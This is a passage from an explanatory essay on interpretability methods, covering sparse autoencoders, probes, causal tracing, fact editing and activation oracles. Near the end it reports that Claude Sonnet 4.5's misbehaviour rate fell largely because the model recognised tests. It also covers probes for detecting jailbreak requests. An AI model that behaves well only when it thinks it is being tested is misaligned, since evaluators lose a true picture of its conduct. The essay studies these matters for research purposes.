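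The scores on these two tests are weaker evidence than they seem, because Hindupur's group chose clusters that break the older designs' assumptions and built SpaDE to handle them. Their other tests used real activations. In a small language model trained on an artificial grammar, SpaDE had items that matched the parts of speech perfectly, while ReLU and JumpReLU scored lower. On a network that had processed photographs from ten classes, SpaDE's best items again matched the classes most closely, with perfect scores for a few, including French horns and petrol pumps. But the researchers had picked those concepts, and only one could apply at a time. Hindupur's group conclude that an autoencoder "determines what can be seen at all", and they don't call SpaDE the best design for every purpose.

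Circular features are a problem for every design that looks for separate directions. In 2024 Joshua Engels and colleagues found that language models represent the days of the week as points around a circle in a plane. An autoencoder could rebuild all seven points exactly with four items that point up, down, left and right, with most days a mixture of two. It could also use seven items, one for each day. The penalty averages about 1.27λ per day with four items and is 1λ with seven, so it favours seven. A researcher who reads the labels of those seven items will learn that the model represents the days of the week but not that it arranges them in a circle, which it would need to work out which day comes three days after Saturday.

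*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) generalises the problem to curves and surfaces of any shape. It distinguishes two ways to describe such a shape. One is to find a group of directions whose combinations include the whole shape, as an ordinary autoencoder can. The other is to place landmarks on the shape and describe each activation as a weighted average of a few of them. Joining nearby landmarks then shows the form, such as a ring. Both are kinds of sparse dictionary learning, so researchers who use the method can choose whether to assume that concepts are directions.

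### Random networks and random dictionaries

Heap's group tested autoencoders much as Thomson had tested factor analysis with his dice. They took Pythia, a family of language models with between 70 million and 7 billion parameters, and replaced the trained weights with random ones, so that the resulting networks couldn't have learned any concepts. They then trained autoencoders on the activations of both the trained and the random networks.

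To score the results, the researchers sampled 100 items from each autoencoder. A large language model wrote a label for each item from examples. It was then given further texts with some words marked, and had to judge from the label whether those words switched the item on. The score was the area under the ROC curve, from signal detection theory, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the largest model, the scores for the random networks overlapped with those for the trained one. Scores fell to about chance only in a control where each occurrence of a word got fresh random numbers, so that no word had a stable representation.

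Heap's group suggest that much of this comes from the text itself. Most words are rare, so the input to a language model is already sparse, and random weights may preserve that sparsity or even increase it. An autoencoder can then find an item that switches on for one word, and the label for that item will be accurate. But in the trained network, items in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect of abstract features, while items from random networks mostly responded to one word or a few.

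The result therefore casts doubt on the scores but doesn't prove that autoencoders find nothing. Heap's group say so, and add that random networks scored relatively low among the smallest models. Adam Karvonen and colleagues had also found that autoencoders recovered far more meaningful structure from trained chess-playing networks than from random ones.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested sparse autoencoders on activations whose features they knew. They generated 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and added together about 20 at a time, as the superposition hypothesis describes. They then gave four kinds of autoencoder the correct dictionary size and number of active features. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three recovered almost none (BatchTopK found 3 of the 3,200),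 yet they reproduced about 67% of the variation in the activations. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real language, all four reproduced 71% of the variation. TopK found 43% of the features and the others found between 7% and 9%, nearly all of them common ones.

A sparse autoencoder can therefore reconstruct its input well without finding the right features, even when the data were built to make the theory true. TopK's success in the simple test fits Hindupur's argument, because TopK assumes a fixed number of active items, which was nearly true in that test.

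Korznikov's group also trained autoencoders on Gemma and a Llama model while restricting what training could change. One version kept the dictionary's directions at their random starting values, another let them move only a limited distance from those values, and a third kept the encoder's directions random. All three did nearly as well as ordinary autoencoders.

| Measure, out of 1 | Fully trained | Constrained |
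|---|---|---|
| Variation in the activations reproduced | .85 | .79 |
| Accuracy of the automatic labels | .90 | .87 |
| Detecting concepts with a few items | .72 | .69 |
| Making targeted changes to the model's answers | .72 | .73 |

Calling these dictionaries "random" understates how much they could learn, because part of each autoencoder could still be trained. In the third version, which produced the reconstruction score in the table, every direction had to keep a similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, where 1 means identical. In a space of thousands of dimensions, a direction can meet that requirement and still have a similarity of 0.6 with almost any feature. The comparison shows that the usual scores can't distinguish a good dictionary from a much worse one, but it doesn't show how good the ordinary dictionaries are.

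### Practical tests

If nobody can check an autoencoder against the true features, researchers might still validate it by showing that it is useful. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, a Google DeepMind team that had put much of its effort into autoencoders, tried this in 2025. They wanted to detect users' harmful requests to a model, including those with a jailbreak, which is text designed to get round the model's safety training.

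The standard method is a linear probe. A researcher labels requests as harmful or harmless and finds the weighted sum of the activation's numbers that best separates the two. The DeepMind team compared this with probes that could use only one or a few items from an autoencoder. The team trained the probes on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, with jailbreaks that had not appeared in training. Some test requests looked harmful but weren't, such as an instruction to repeat a dangerous-sounding question in capital letters. The team expected probes using a few meaningful items to work better on new cases than probes using thousands of raw numbers, which might fit accidental patterns in the training data.

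The linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. A single autoencoder latent couldn't separate even the training examples. About 20 latents could, but they did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the new jailbreaks. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed about half of that gap. A linear probe trained on the autoencoder's reconstructions also did worse than one trained on the original activations, so the reconstructions had lost some relevant information. The team gave autoencoder research a lower priority and suggested that the field had invested too much in it.

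A linear probe is also a direction in the space of activations. The probe could detect harmful intent along a direction that the autoencoder had not isolated, so the experiment counts against the autoencoder but supports a modest version of the theory behind it. The team acknowledged that this direction might be a mixture of many of the model's concepts.

Other groups had similar results. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared autoencoders with simple alternatives on 113 tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player, and found no advantage for autoencoders. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they describe being repeatedly "tricked by promising results" that disappeared once they found a strong method for comparison. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues tested autoencoders on 500 concepts and also tried to make a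 model mention a chosen concept in its answers. Asking the model to mention the concept worked better than turning up the autoencoder's feature for it.

The interpretability researcher Sam Marks objected that the DeepMind test didn't measure what autoencoders are supposed to do. Even a perfect list of a model's concepts might not make a better detector, because nothing guarantees that a rule using few concepts carries over to new cases. The DeepMind researchers replied that a small gap would not have troubled them, but a large one suggested that the autoencoder had missed the right concepts. They also pointed to the repeated failures. Marks is right about the logic of the single test, but the repeated failures are hard to dismiss as evidence about how useful autoencoders are.

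Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts*, defended autoencoders more generally. In all the failed tasks, the researcher already knew the concept and wanted to detect it, remove it or bring it out. An autoencoder has no advantage there, since its reconstruction contains less information than the original activation. It is useful because it produces a list of candidate concepts nobody had thought of. Rajiv Movva and colleagues, for example, used one to study what makes people click on news headlines, and Anthropic researchers used a related tool to study what a model represents after writing the first line of a poem.

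In a small example from the DeepMind study, the team used their autoencoder to discover that the harmful and harmless requests in their data differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. They corrected this before running the comparison. Kantamneni's group found, however, that simpler methods could expose such flaws about as well. Peng's distinction fits the pattern of successes and failures, but it still needs more tests that give other discovery methods a fair chance.

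This defence also relies less on the theory. A list of candidates can be useful even if the network doesn't compute with the items on it, just as the Big Five can describe people without causing their behaviour. In the discussion of the DeepMind results, one participant compared autoencoders to clustering methods and doubted that they would discover a model's "true representational directions". Marks agreed and said he had always used them that way. He thought many others had hoped for a complete and accurate inventory and had more reason to be disappointed.

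### The strong feature hypothesis

A year earlier, Lewis Smith, the first author of the DeepMind study, had criticised the hope for a complete inventory of features. In *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024), he separates two claims that people often treat as one. The weak claim is that networks represent some or many features as directions, and he thinks the evidence for it is good. The strong claim is that they represent all or nearly all features this way. Much work on autoencoders also assumes that each direction has a single meaning that people can understand. If the strong claim and this assumption are both true, a large enough catalogue of features would fully describe the model.

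He doubts that the world divides into simple concepts. "Dog" might be one concept or a group of breeds. A longer dictionary can always split it further, and a dictionary of unlimited length could have an item for every piece of training data. A model that represents three colours and three shapes needs six features, but a large autoencoder might list the nine combinations instead, for the same reason that it might learn "red triangle". The longer list would look like progress, but it would obscure the six features the model uses.

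Some features may also make no sense in isolation. A computer program often keeps a count of how many times it has repeated a step. The count affects what the program does but corresponds to nothing in the input or output, so someone who studied only the inputs that make it go up would have trouble recognising it. Researchers who rank features by how easily they can label them will tend to discard features like this. The ranking then favours evidence that agrees with the theory, the danger Nickles described.

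Lewis Smith's deepest objection comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that a system can know something without representing it explicitly. The chess program AlphaZero may prefer one move to another because it has searched through many possible continuations. Its preference is real and well founded, but the reason for it may not be stored anywhere in the program. Similarly, many animals behave in ways that spread their genes without representing that goal. If a language model could pursue a goal in this way, a complete list of its features might not include the goal. The list might then fail to rule out certain kinds of harmful behaviour, which Elhage's group had hoped it would do. Smith thinks sparse autoencoders may still work perfectly well for finding examples of dangerous features, as opposed to proving that there are none.

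Defenders of features can point to experiments that change a model's behaviour as the theory predicts. In 2024 Anthropic found an item in one of its models that was active for the Golden Gate Bridge. When researchers turned it up, the chatbot brought the bridge into its answers whatever the subject. Others found a single direction that controls whether a model refuses a request. In replies to comments on his essay, Lewis Smith called such examples the biggest reason to believe in directions. They are better evidence than labels because they show that a direction affects the model's behaviour, not only that an item goes along with a topic.

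The interventions support the weak claim. A few hundred successes would not show that the remaining features are directions too, and some interventions have failed. One commenter on the essay had tested many concepts with his colleagues and found that many could not be steered reliably by adding a direction. A successful intervention doesn't validate the rest of the dictionary either, since in Korznikov's comparison the constrained autoencoders made targeted changes as well as the fully trained ones.

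If a model has a definite set of features, as the strong hypothesis claims, then large, well-trained autoencoders should converge on the same set. Researchers can check this without knowing the true features. Lewis Smith wrote in 2024 that he knew of no evidence for such convergence, even in toy models. TopK's near-perfect score in Korznikov's simplest test has since provided some evidence, but only for artificial data in which every feature is equally common. For real language models, Paulo and Belrose reported in 2025 that autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features, the same kind of disagreement that led Regnault to reject mercury thermometers.

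## Locating facts and circuits: what other interpretability tools suggest

Researchers also study neural networks with tools that don't use a dictionary of features. Each tool makes a different picture of the network seem natural.

- A probe, like the linear ones that the DeepMind team compared with autoencoders, predicts a property of the input from the network's activations. If it is accurate, it is tempting to say that the network stores this information, although the network may never use it.
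- In activation patching, a researcher copies an activation from one run of the network into another and checks whether the output changes. Components that change the output look like parts of a circuit, a portion of the network that does one job.
- Parameter decomposition splits the network's weights into pieces and looks for the few pieces that each input needs. These look like mechanisms, and the activations look like the material that passes through them.

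One form of activation patching led to a well-known theory about where language models keep facts.

### Causal tracing

A language model that reads "The Space Needle is located in the city of" will predict "Seattle". Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, wanted to know where in the network such a fact is stored. Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times:

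1. The model reads the prompt normally, and the researchers save every activation.
2. They add random noise to the numbers that represent "Space Needle", and the model usually gets the answer wrong.
3. They repeat the noisy run but put back one saved activation, at one word and one layer.

The effect of an activation is the probability of the right answer in the third run minus its probability in the second.

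Meng's group did this for 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single activation in layer 15, at the end of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between words, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each word separately. At the end of the name, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. Meng's group proposed that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject when the model processes the end of its name.

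They tested this by editing facts. Their editing method, ROME, treats a matrix W of MLP weights as a memory. A list of numbers k that stands for the subject retrieves another list v that stands for what the model knows about it, so Wk = v. To move the Space Needle to Paris, they look for a list v* that makes the model answer "Paris", and then change the weights. In its simplest form the change is

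W′ = W + (v* − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk).

Multiplying W′ by k gives v*, and multiplying it by any subject's list that is at right angles to k gives the same result as before. ROME uses a version that also allows for subjects whose lists overlap.

On a standard test of 10,000 facts, ROME made the model give the new answer 99.8% of the time. Ordinary further training of one layer achieved 99.6%, so this score is poor evidence for the memory theory. Harder tests, in which an edit had to carry over to paraphrases without changing other facts, gave better evidence. ROME did both at once, while the other methods achieved one at the expense of the other.

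The idea that MLPs are memories predates causal tracing. Mor Geva and colleagues proposed it in 2021, and Teuvo Kohonen and James Anderson had described matrices as memories in 1972. Causal tracing added a claim about where in the network facts are stored. A method that restores one place at a time will rank some places above others even if a fact is spread across many layers, so we can infer less about the network from such a map than it seems. The case doesn't fit the first step of Gigerenzer's heuristic, however, because Meng's group introduced causal tracing and the theory in the same paper, before anyone could have used the tool routinely.

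### Editing facts in the wrong place

If causal tracing shows where a model stores a fact, an edit should work best there. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* using 652 facts that GPT-J, a 28-layer model with 6 billion parameters, completed correctly. For each fact, they compared the tracing effect at a layer with how much editing that layer with ROME raised the probability of a false answer.

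Tracing located many of the facts outside layers 4 to 9, the layers that editing methods normally change. Yet edits at layer 6 achieved 99% of the possible increase on average. The correlation between tracing and editing results at that layer was −.13, so edits worked slightly less well for facts that tracing had located there. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero.

| What Hase's group used to predict an edit's success | Variation explained |
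|---|---|
| The layer they edited | 94.7% |
| The tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Both | 94.8% |

The table slightly understates tracing's value, because ROME scored above 96% at every layer Hase's group tried except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But the group also used three other editing methods and four other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Across all the combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most when the goal was to make the model give the right answer despite the noise, which imitates causal tracing.

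Hase's group suggest that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do". Each layer of a language model adds to a running total, so a strong edit in one layer can override what the others contribute. Meng's group had already conjectured that any of the middle MLPs could store any fact. If so, a successful edit shows that a layer can hold a fact, but doesn't show that it held the original one. Hase's group still think causal tracing helps show where a model carries information while it processes text, but they think where to change the model is a separate question.

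Researchers continued to use tracing to guide their edits. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) extended the approach to a different kind of language model, and *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) used tracing to choose which layer of a two-layer toy model to edit. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a more general reason for caution. Causal tracing measures a well-defined effect, but a large effect can't show that a fact is located in one place if other paths through the network would also have produced the answer. Networks do have such paths. When Thomas McGrath and colleagues disabled components that had seemed important, others sometimes compensated.

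### Tens of thousands of explanations

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted how many explanations of a single network could pass the usual tests. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute "exclusive or" (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to try every possible circuit.

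They first looked for circuits that still computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed, and found 85. They then tried to explain each circuit by labelling its neurons with logical operations such as AND and OR. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 consistent sets of labels, for a total of 45,543 explanations.

Méloux's group then started from an algorithm and looked for it in the network. A network could compute XOR by checking that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs aren't both 1. It could also check whether the first input is 1 without the second, or the second without the first. The group tested two algorithms by changing their internal values, making the matching changes in the network, and comparing the outputs. Both algorithms matched the network perfectly, and the group found 159 ways to map them onto the network's neurons.

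The number depends on what counts as a different explanation. Méloux's group counts the same algorithm in different neurons as two explanations, and some of its circuits may differ by only a neuron or a connection. The finding that two different algorithms both passed is harder to dismiss. Selecting for simplicity still left more than one explanation.

Larger networks made the problem worse. The median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 in networks with two neurons in each hidden layer to 910,000 in networks with five. No network had only one explanation. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number, but going beyond about four operations didn't reduce it further. Méloux's group also trained a much larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone. They had no way to count explanations in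 a full language model, and they acknowledge that such models might behave differently.

Having many explanations may not matter to someone who only wants to predict or control a network. Méloux's group point out that physicists have two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world differently but make the same predictions. Explanations of a neural network, however, may agree on tested inputs and disagree on new ones, so anyone who wants to predict its behavior in unfamiliar situations needs to know which is right.

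### Controls with random networks

The title of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* refers to a 2009 study. Researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found places in its brain whose activity seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. They had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, so some were bound to pass by chance.

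*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends checking an interpretability result against networks with random weights, as Heap's group did with autoencoders. A researcher runs the same analysis on the trained network and on, say, 100 random ones, and calculates

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random networks).

If ten of the 100 do as well as the trained network, p is 11/101, or about .11, and the result isn't significant by the usual standard of .05.

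The team applied this test to BERT, an older language model from Google. They trained probes to tell positive from negative film reviews, and the probes did much better than guessing at every layer. But the team couldn't statistically distinguish the trained network from the random ones at any layer. Words like "awful" indicate whether a review is positive or negative, and enough of that information survives random layers for a probe to find it. The result therefore doesn't show that BERT has learned nothing about sentiment.

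A second experiment examined the claim that language models contain a map of the world. The team used probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from a small Pythia model's activations for their names. The embeddings, which are the lists of numbers that represent words before any layer processes them, already explained about 45% of the variation. Passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38%, while the trained layers did better than the random ones. The trained model therefore adds something to the map, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

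### Mechanisms in the weights

Neuroscientists mostly study the activity of neurons and seldom the strength of the connections between them. Sharkey (2025), in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, suspects this is partly because connection strengths are much harder to measure in a living brain. Interpretability researchers adopted this focus on activity, although they can read every weight in a network exactly. If he is right, the limits of neuroscientists' instruments shaped the theories of a field that doesn't have those limits. He offers this only as speculation, and a simpler possible explanation is that activations are easier to interpret than weights, because a researcher can look at the inputs that produce them.

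Sharkey is one of the developers of parameter decomposition at Goodfire, an interpretability company. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied a new version of it to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They write each matrix of weights as a sum of simple pieces,

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

where each piece responds to one direction v in the incoming activation and adds to one direction u in the outgoing one. Training looks for pieces that add up to the original weights and keeps the number needed for any one input as small as possible. The researchers must also be able to switch off the unneeded pieces in any combination without changing the output, so the training procedure searches for the combinations that would do the most damage.

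Parameter decomposition has recovered known mechanisms in toy models. In the language model, Bushnaq's group used what they had learned about a few pieces to change by hand how the model predicts emoticons. This is better evidence than a plausible label. But the method assumes that a network uses only some of its mechanisms on each input, and training rewards pieces that fit this assumption. The group acknowledges that one would first have to accept that such mechanisms exist outside toy networks.

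Sharkey draws a theory from parameter decomposition. He argues that mechanisms are the basic units of a network, and that a feature is just a property of the input that activates a particular mechanism. The researcher Adam Shai replaced "parameter decomposition" with "activation decomposition" in Sharkey's argument to show that much the same case could be made for the older approach. Sharkey answered that parameter decomposition keeps most of the older ideas but should make terms like "feature" less confusing. He and his colleagues designed it to solve problems they had found in the theory of features, so they were dissatisfied with a theory before they had the tool. Gigerenzer's heuristic predicts that other researchers will be slow to accept mechanisms as the basic units until they use parameter decomposition themselves.

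### Activations described in words

Some newer tools describe activations in ordinary language. *Activation Oracles* (2025) presents language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. A researcher inserts the activations into the oracle's prompt, where words would normally go, and asks a question about them in English.

Natural Language Autoencoders, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2026, describe a model's activations in English without being given a question. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) explains that one copy of the model turns an activation into a written description, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from that description. Training rewards both copies for an accurate reconstruction. The design resembles a sparse autoencoder with English in place of the dictionary. The descriptions are easy to read, but some contain false claims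 about the text the model was processing, and further training doesn't make these errors rarer.

A tool that always produces sentences encourages people to think that an activation contains a thought a sentence could express. The model that writes the descriptions can also add plausible details that the activation doesn't support. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) lists that model's language priors as one possible source of these details.

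Researchers can measure such errors when they know what the tool should find. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation*, Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026) used models that had learned a secret word in training but never wrote it. They asked four oracles to recover the word and compared ways of estimating how far to trust the answers, with 6,000 samples for each combination of oracle and method. Asking the oracles to state their confidence as a number gave no useful signal. Asking for twenty answers and checking how often they agreed worked better. If the researchers could list the possible words beforehand, the best method was to have the oracle score each one. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) uses a related check, in which a tool has to name a concept that the model needs to fill in a blank.

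### What should lead

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, argue that theory already guides the empirical work, often without anyone examining it. One example is the assumption that a network has a single correct division into parts. Biologists study ecosystems, organs and cells without asking which level is the true one, and Williams and colleagues think a division of a network should likewise be judged by what it helps people explain, predict or change. Another is the use of the word "feature" for either a direction inside the network or the thing in the world that the direction represents, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Researchers who confuse the two may think they have learned what a network represents when they have only learned how it does so.

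Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, set a stricter standard. An explanation must give the same outputs as the network, and its intermediate steps must also match the network's activations, layer by layer. They argue that each network has one ideal explanation of this kind. They also conjecture that people can understand the algorithms that networks learn, and argue that interpretability can succeed only if this is true. Their standard would rule out many explanations that only reproduce a network's behaviour. But Méloux's group also checked internal steps and still found many explanations, so the available tests may not be able to identify the ideal explanation even if there is one.

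Interpretability researchers often call their field "pre-paradigmatic", Kuhn's description of a science without shared concepts and methods. *Mech Interp Lacks Good Paradigms* agrees and warns that without better concepts, experiments amount to little more than collecting facts. Sharkey disagrees. He thinks interpretability inherited its paradigm from neuroscience, including the idea that networks represent things and the practice of disabling parts to see what they do. On his account, researchers first treated single neurons as the units of a network, then turned to features, and entered a crisis in 2025 when sparse autoencoders disappointed them. He grants that whether the field has its own paradigm depends on whether one sees it as a branch of neuroscience or of machine learning, and doubts that the answer should much affect what researchers do.

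Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind wants to judge interpretability methods by their results on practical tasks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains why the team gave up trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. The team had tested autoencoders on harmful requests, and felt that it had learned far more from such tests than from improving how accurately and sparsely autoencoders rebuilt activations. Its example for future work to follow is a test of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude's rate of misbehaviour had fallen to 0%, but largely because it had become better at recognising tests. When Anthropic researchers subtracted a direction associated with this awareness from its activations, the rate rose to about 8%. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) stressed that this simple method had worked better than more complicated ones.

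One critic replied in the comments that important discoveries usually come from curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be useful for. Nanda's team leaves room for exploration but wants researchers to check regularly that it is productive. A practical test would have exposed some of autoencoders' weaknesses earlier, but it is less useful for deciding whether a theory is true. For example, ROME is good at changing facts, but its success gave little support to the map of where facts are stored that had inspired it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adds that practical tests also need controls, since a useless method can score well by chance.

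### What full access makes possible

Interpretability researchers can read a network's connections and change the equivalent of one belief while leaving the rest alone, which psychologists can't do with a person. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that these researchers can observe a network exactly, repeat any experiment perfectly, and intervene at any point. Researchers can also build networks whose workings they know, or random ones that have learned nothing. Thomson had to use dice to simulate a mind without general intelligence, and he couldn't then examine a real mind to see which account was right.

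This access helps only if researchers make the right intervention. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives the example of a network that copies its input, 0 or 1, to two places, A and B, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. If a researcher switches off either one, the network still works through the other, so she can't tell whether the right explanation is A, B or both. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help, because A and B are equally simple. But if she sets A to 1 while the input is 0, the output changes to 1, and the same happens with B. Only an explanation that includes both A and B can predict both results. In a large network, the spare paths may operate only in some contexts, and researchers don't yet know how to find the interventions that would reveal them.
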